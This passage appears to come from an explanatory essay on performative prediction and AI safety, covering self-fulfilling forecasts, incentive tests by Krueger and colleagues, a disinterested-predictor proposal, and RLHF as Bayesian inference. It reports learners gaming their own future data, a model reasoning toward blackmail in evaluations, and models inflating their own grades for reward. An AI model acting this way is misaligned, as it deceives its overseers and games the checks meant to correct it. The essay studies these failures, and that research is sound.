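$$\frac{dL}{dp} = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)} - 0.8\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term treats the chance of selling out as fixed and measures only the forecast's accuracy. The second accounts for the forecast's effect on that chance. At $p = 0.95$ the terms are 1.89 and −2.36, so a learner that uses only the first lowers its forecast, while one that uses both raises it.

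Ordinary training on recorded outcomes computes only the first term. An algorithm that publishes various forecasts, waits for the results and keeps whatever scored best uses the same loss but includes both terms.

### Honest forecasts can still change the world

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper distinguishes a model that scores best when its own influence is counted from a stable model, which best fits the data that its own use produces. In the concert example, the first model forecasts about 0.96 (or 0.04) and the stable model forecasts 0.5.

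Repeated retraining leads to the stable forecast here. If the website starts with a forecast of 0.95 and retrains on the results, its forecast moves to 0.86, then 0.79, then 0.73, and reaches 0.55 after ten rounds. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when the loss function is suitably curved and the data does not respond too strongly to the model. But a stable forecast can still score badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that look for stable models converge on the model with the highest loss.

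Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study scoring rules that reward honesty when the forecaster has no influence on events. They show that when the forecaster does have influence, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probability it produces, so honesty and score usually conflict. For events with two outcomes, a scoring rule can make this error arbitrarily small, but only by making accuracy matter enormously more at some probabilities than at others. For three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small in general.

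They recommend changing the procedure instead, by holding the outcome probabilities fixed while choosing the forecast and then repeating, as retraining does. This leads to honest forecasts but doesn't always determine which one the system gives. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be exactly right. Their formula implies that retraining ends at 10 percent if it starts anywhere below 60 percent, and at 90 percent if it starts above 60. The bank could therefore fail because of an arbitrary first forecast, even though the training never favored a run.

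### Predict-O-Matic

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski explored this problem in a 2019 story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. A company is building a machine that will predict everything from the weather to politics. An intern points out that it can't be a passive observer if everyone uses it, because stocks will rise when it predicts they will. Several different predictions might each come true if the machine made them, and it isn't clear what would determine which one it makes. The characters then argue about whether its learning process would favor manipulation.

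One reply is that training would remove any part of the machine that gave up accuracy now to make the world more predictable later. Giving up accuracy raises the current loss, so gradient descent weakens that part, and ordinary prediction training doesn't reward the later benefit. This is a good reply for the concert, where 0.95 is a worse forecast than 0.86 when scored against the results. It doesn't help with the bank run, because forecasts of 10 and 90 percent are equally accurate and neither requires giving up accuracy.

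*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* argues that even a Predict-O-Matic with only a rough, outside view of itself could produce self-fulfilling prophecies if it believes that extremely accurate predictors exist.

### Testing whether learners exploit their influence

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests in which a learner could improve its score either by doing the task or by changing its own future data. They call the incentive to change the data "hidden" if the learner does not act on it.

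In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step and removes 1 from the expected squared error at the next.

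Learners that used ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common tuning method that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. With large populations, the learners often gave the dishonest prediction. The loss function was the same, but the copying step favored learners that had benefited from their own influence.

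In the second test, the learner played a game against its own past actions. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately and gained it one point at the next step. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so a learner that cared only about its current reward should never cooperate. Plain learners passed this test too, but learners in large populations often failed it.

Some failures occurred even when the copying happened after every step, too soon for any learner to collect a delayed benefit. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because a learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its current reward tends to be higher. They found the same effect in Q-learning without a population, where the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. A discount factor of zero is therefore not enough to make a learner ignore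 its future.

To remedy this, they rotated the learners among copies of the environment, so that one learner's influence benefited another. This reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly normal levels in most settings, but cooperation still reached 20 percent with ten learners and copying after every step.

The remedy did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news service, where a recommender predicted which articles people would click. Showing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests more and altered the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60 percent. Because the researchers wrote users' responses into the simulation, it can't show how large these effects are in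 real news services. It does show that a developer can introduce an incentive to influence people by changing how training selects among versions of the system, even if the loss stays the same.

### Keeping the credit out of training

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a training process that would exclude this kind of selection. It would be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no step favors a predictor because of what happens after people use it. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its developers use only that data to choose between saved versions. If they later observe the effects of its predictions, they may add those observations to the dataset for a future training run, as ordinary facts to explain.

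This would exclude the second term of the concert equation and the copying step in the tests by Krueger and colleagues. It would not prevent the bank run, because retraining on later data can still settle on a forecast of 90 percent. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice among self-consistent forecasts to a separate program around the predictor. That program can choose the safer forecast by explicit rules that people can inspect.

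Bengio and colleagues also consider whether training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They prove that the probability of this is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and the second is how much training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies this by at most a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million. The theorem doesn't establish either number, but they argue that both should be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in training would favor those errors.

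Fixed training data can still be harmful, because a model that learns to continue human writing may imitate the goals in it, including a wish to survive. Bengio and colleagues want to convert most text into statements such as "this person wrote that", so that the predictor explains people's goals instead of imitating them. They specify what this conversion must achieve but do not yet have an algorithm for it.

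### Language models as active inference agents

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that language models already fit active inference, except that they lack a fast path from their actions back to their perception. Like the agents in that theory, a language model has a generative model that it improves by reducing prediction error. Text is its sensory input, and training is its perception. It can also act, since people publish its text, carry out its plans, feed its output to other software and pick up ideas from it. But new versions came about once a year, and little of what earlier versions had caused reached their training data.

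Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways to close this loop, from slowest to fastest. Developers may train a new model on web pages that contain an older model's text, fine-tune a model on its conversations with users, or update it continuously as it works. The researchers expect companies to do this for commercial reasons, because it would help models adapt to new information.

"Predictive Minds: LLMs As Atypical Active Inference Agents" predicts that a tighter feedback loop between a model's actions and its perception of their effects would make the model more aware of itself. The paper compares a present-day model to a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras. Knowing their own hair color would help this person find themselves on the screens, but waving a hand would work much better. The paper also predicts that closing the loop would give models a drive to change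 the world to match their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them agents.

*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a companion post based mainly on Kulveit's ideas, is more careful about that second prediction. It calls the claim that models can act "borderline obvious", is moderately confident that the loop will close, and labels the consequences speculative. Suppose a model finds a very good way to explain a formula. Users learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next model then gets a lower loss if it contains the same computation. The model's beliefs have made the world more like them, but according to the post this does not mean that the model wants or intends anything. The post instead describes a system in which the model and the world move towards each other.

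This caveat seems right, so *Predictive Minds* seems to overstate the case when it describes a drive. In the example, training gives the next model credit for predicting the explanation, and would give it the same credit if a textbook author had made the explanation popular. So training doesn't favor causing the text over predicting it. Explanations that spread are still more likely to reappear in later models, as popular phrases do.

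In the concert example, retraining on outcomes that the forecasts had influenced moved both the forecast and the chance of selling out towards 0.5. If the chance had always equaled the forecast, retraining would have left any forecast unchanged. Neither case produces a search for forecasts that make the world more predictable. Such a search requires training to credit forecasts for their effect on the world, as population-based training does.

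Kulveit argues that some fixed expectations work as goals in people, and prediction training also doesn't supply these. Even if a pure predictor's outputs affected its later inputs, and training gave it credit for that influence, it would be more like the surprise-minimizing agents that played Tetris than like a robot with a preference for a warm room.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) provides experimental evidence for one part of the loop: text about AI can make later models behave somewhat like the AI it describes. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of such text. Adding artificial documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave noticeably more, and adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Because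 the researchers chose the documents, the experiment doesn't show that a model would produce such text to influence its successors.

### Goals as a kind of prediction

A July 2026 post, *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, tries to define goals without referring to reward. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to come true because the predictor holds it. For example, someone who believes they are about to pick up a glass of water usually does. A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and whose truth depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" is not a goal because it doesn't depend on the predictor's actions, and "I will freeze" is not because the predictor considers it unlikely.

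The post applies this idea to tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The model often recognized that a test scenario was artificial, yet it behaved badly in about a quarter of the cases in which it thought it was being evaluated. An agent with a stable preference for looking good should have behaved well in these cases. The post suggests that Gemini instead works out what kind of scenario it is in and produces the most coherent continuation. In one test involving blackmail, its reasoning included the sentence "This perfectly fits the scenario."

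This explanation fits the finding that Gemini's behavior changed with its interpretation of the test. But reward training could have taught it to do what a puzzle's author seems to expect, which would produce much the same behavior. The post also cites an experiment in which changing a model's description of its own identity affected its harmful choices about as much as changing its assigned goal. This supports the idea that models' goals depend heavily on context, but it doesn't show that prediction alone produces those goals.

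The definition of a goal also seems too broad. Someone who goes for a run expects to be tired afterwards, and the tiredness depends on the run, but it isn't the reason for running. The definition is too narrow in another respect, as the post acknowledges, because a future Olympian may train for years while considering a medal unlikely. The post's tentative solution is a strong bias in favor of "I will win a medal" that makes other beliefs adapt to it. This is much like the temperature agent's fixed expectation of 37 degrees, so it raises the same question of where the expectation comes from. The post has no full mathematical model yet.

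### Prediction first, reward second

In the best-known method of adding a reward after the prediction stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer. The language model then trains to get high scores from the second model, often with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. If $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ the new one and $r(x)$ the reward for a reply $x$, training maximizes

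$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)] - \lambda\,D_{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi_0]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring reply. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note that this would be a poor result even if the reward were perfect, because people also want variety. They show that with the penalty, the best model is

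$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, and the evidence is a pretend observation that the reply is a good one, which has probability $e^{r(x)/\lambda}$. (For this to be a probability, rewards must be zero or negative.)

Dividing $J$ by $\lambda$ and reversing its sign gives a variational free energy:

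$$F(\pi) = D_{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi_0] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)/\lambda]$$

As before, the first term is complexity and the second is accuracy, which here measures how well the model's replies fit the pretend observation. Suppose the original model gives a helpful reply, with reward 0, 10 percent of the time and a curt reply, with reward −1, the other 90 percent, and let $\lambda = 1$.

| Share of helpful replies | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
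|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (original model) | 0 | −0.90 | 0.90 |
| 23% (best model) | 0.07 | −0.77 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |

With a weaker penalty of $\lambda = 0.2$, the best model is helpful 94 percent of the time.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong way to think about this kind of training. They note that reward without the penalty leads to repetitive text, while some methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. They connect their view to active inference, which also describes an agent as trying to match a distribution. Their view explains well why the penalty preserves the variety of a model's replies.

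The free-energy description is much less informative about whether the model has goals. Maximizing $J$ and minimizing $F$ select the same model, so anything the reward favors is still favored when training is described as minimizing $F$. The free energy here also concerns what the model will write, whereas in the heater example it concerned what was true, and the model "updates" by behaving differently. The formula has no information gain term, so it gives no separate reason for curiosity.

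The penalty limits how far a reward can change behavior. A reply that the original model would never give stays at zero probability. For any other reply, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds by at most about 2.7 if $\lambda = 1$, but by about 485 million if $\lambda = 0.05$, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million reply the usual one. The penalty also offers little protection if the original model already imitates people who lie or seek power.

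Real training may not reach the ideal solution. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. The penalty can raise the score from the learned reward without improving what people wanted. Korbak and colleagues likewise warn that language models can exploit errors in the learned reward. They add that their theory doesn't yet explain how reward grows in experiments with distance from the original model.

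The same mathematics applies to a model that takes many actions in a row. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves this for whole sequences of states, where sequences with higher total reward become more probable. If the reward depends on what the actions cause, such training meets both conditions for giving the model a reason to change the world, and the penalty only limits how strongly the model acts on that reason. The language models that learned to inflate their own grades had also gone through prediction training first, but they learned to inflate them because doing so increased their reward.
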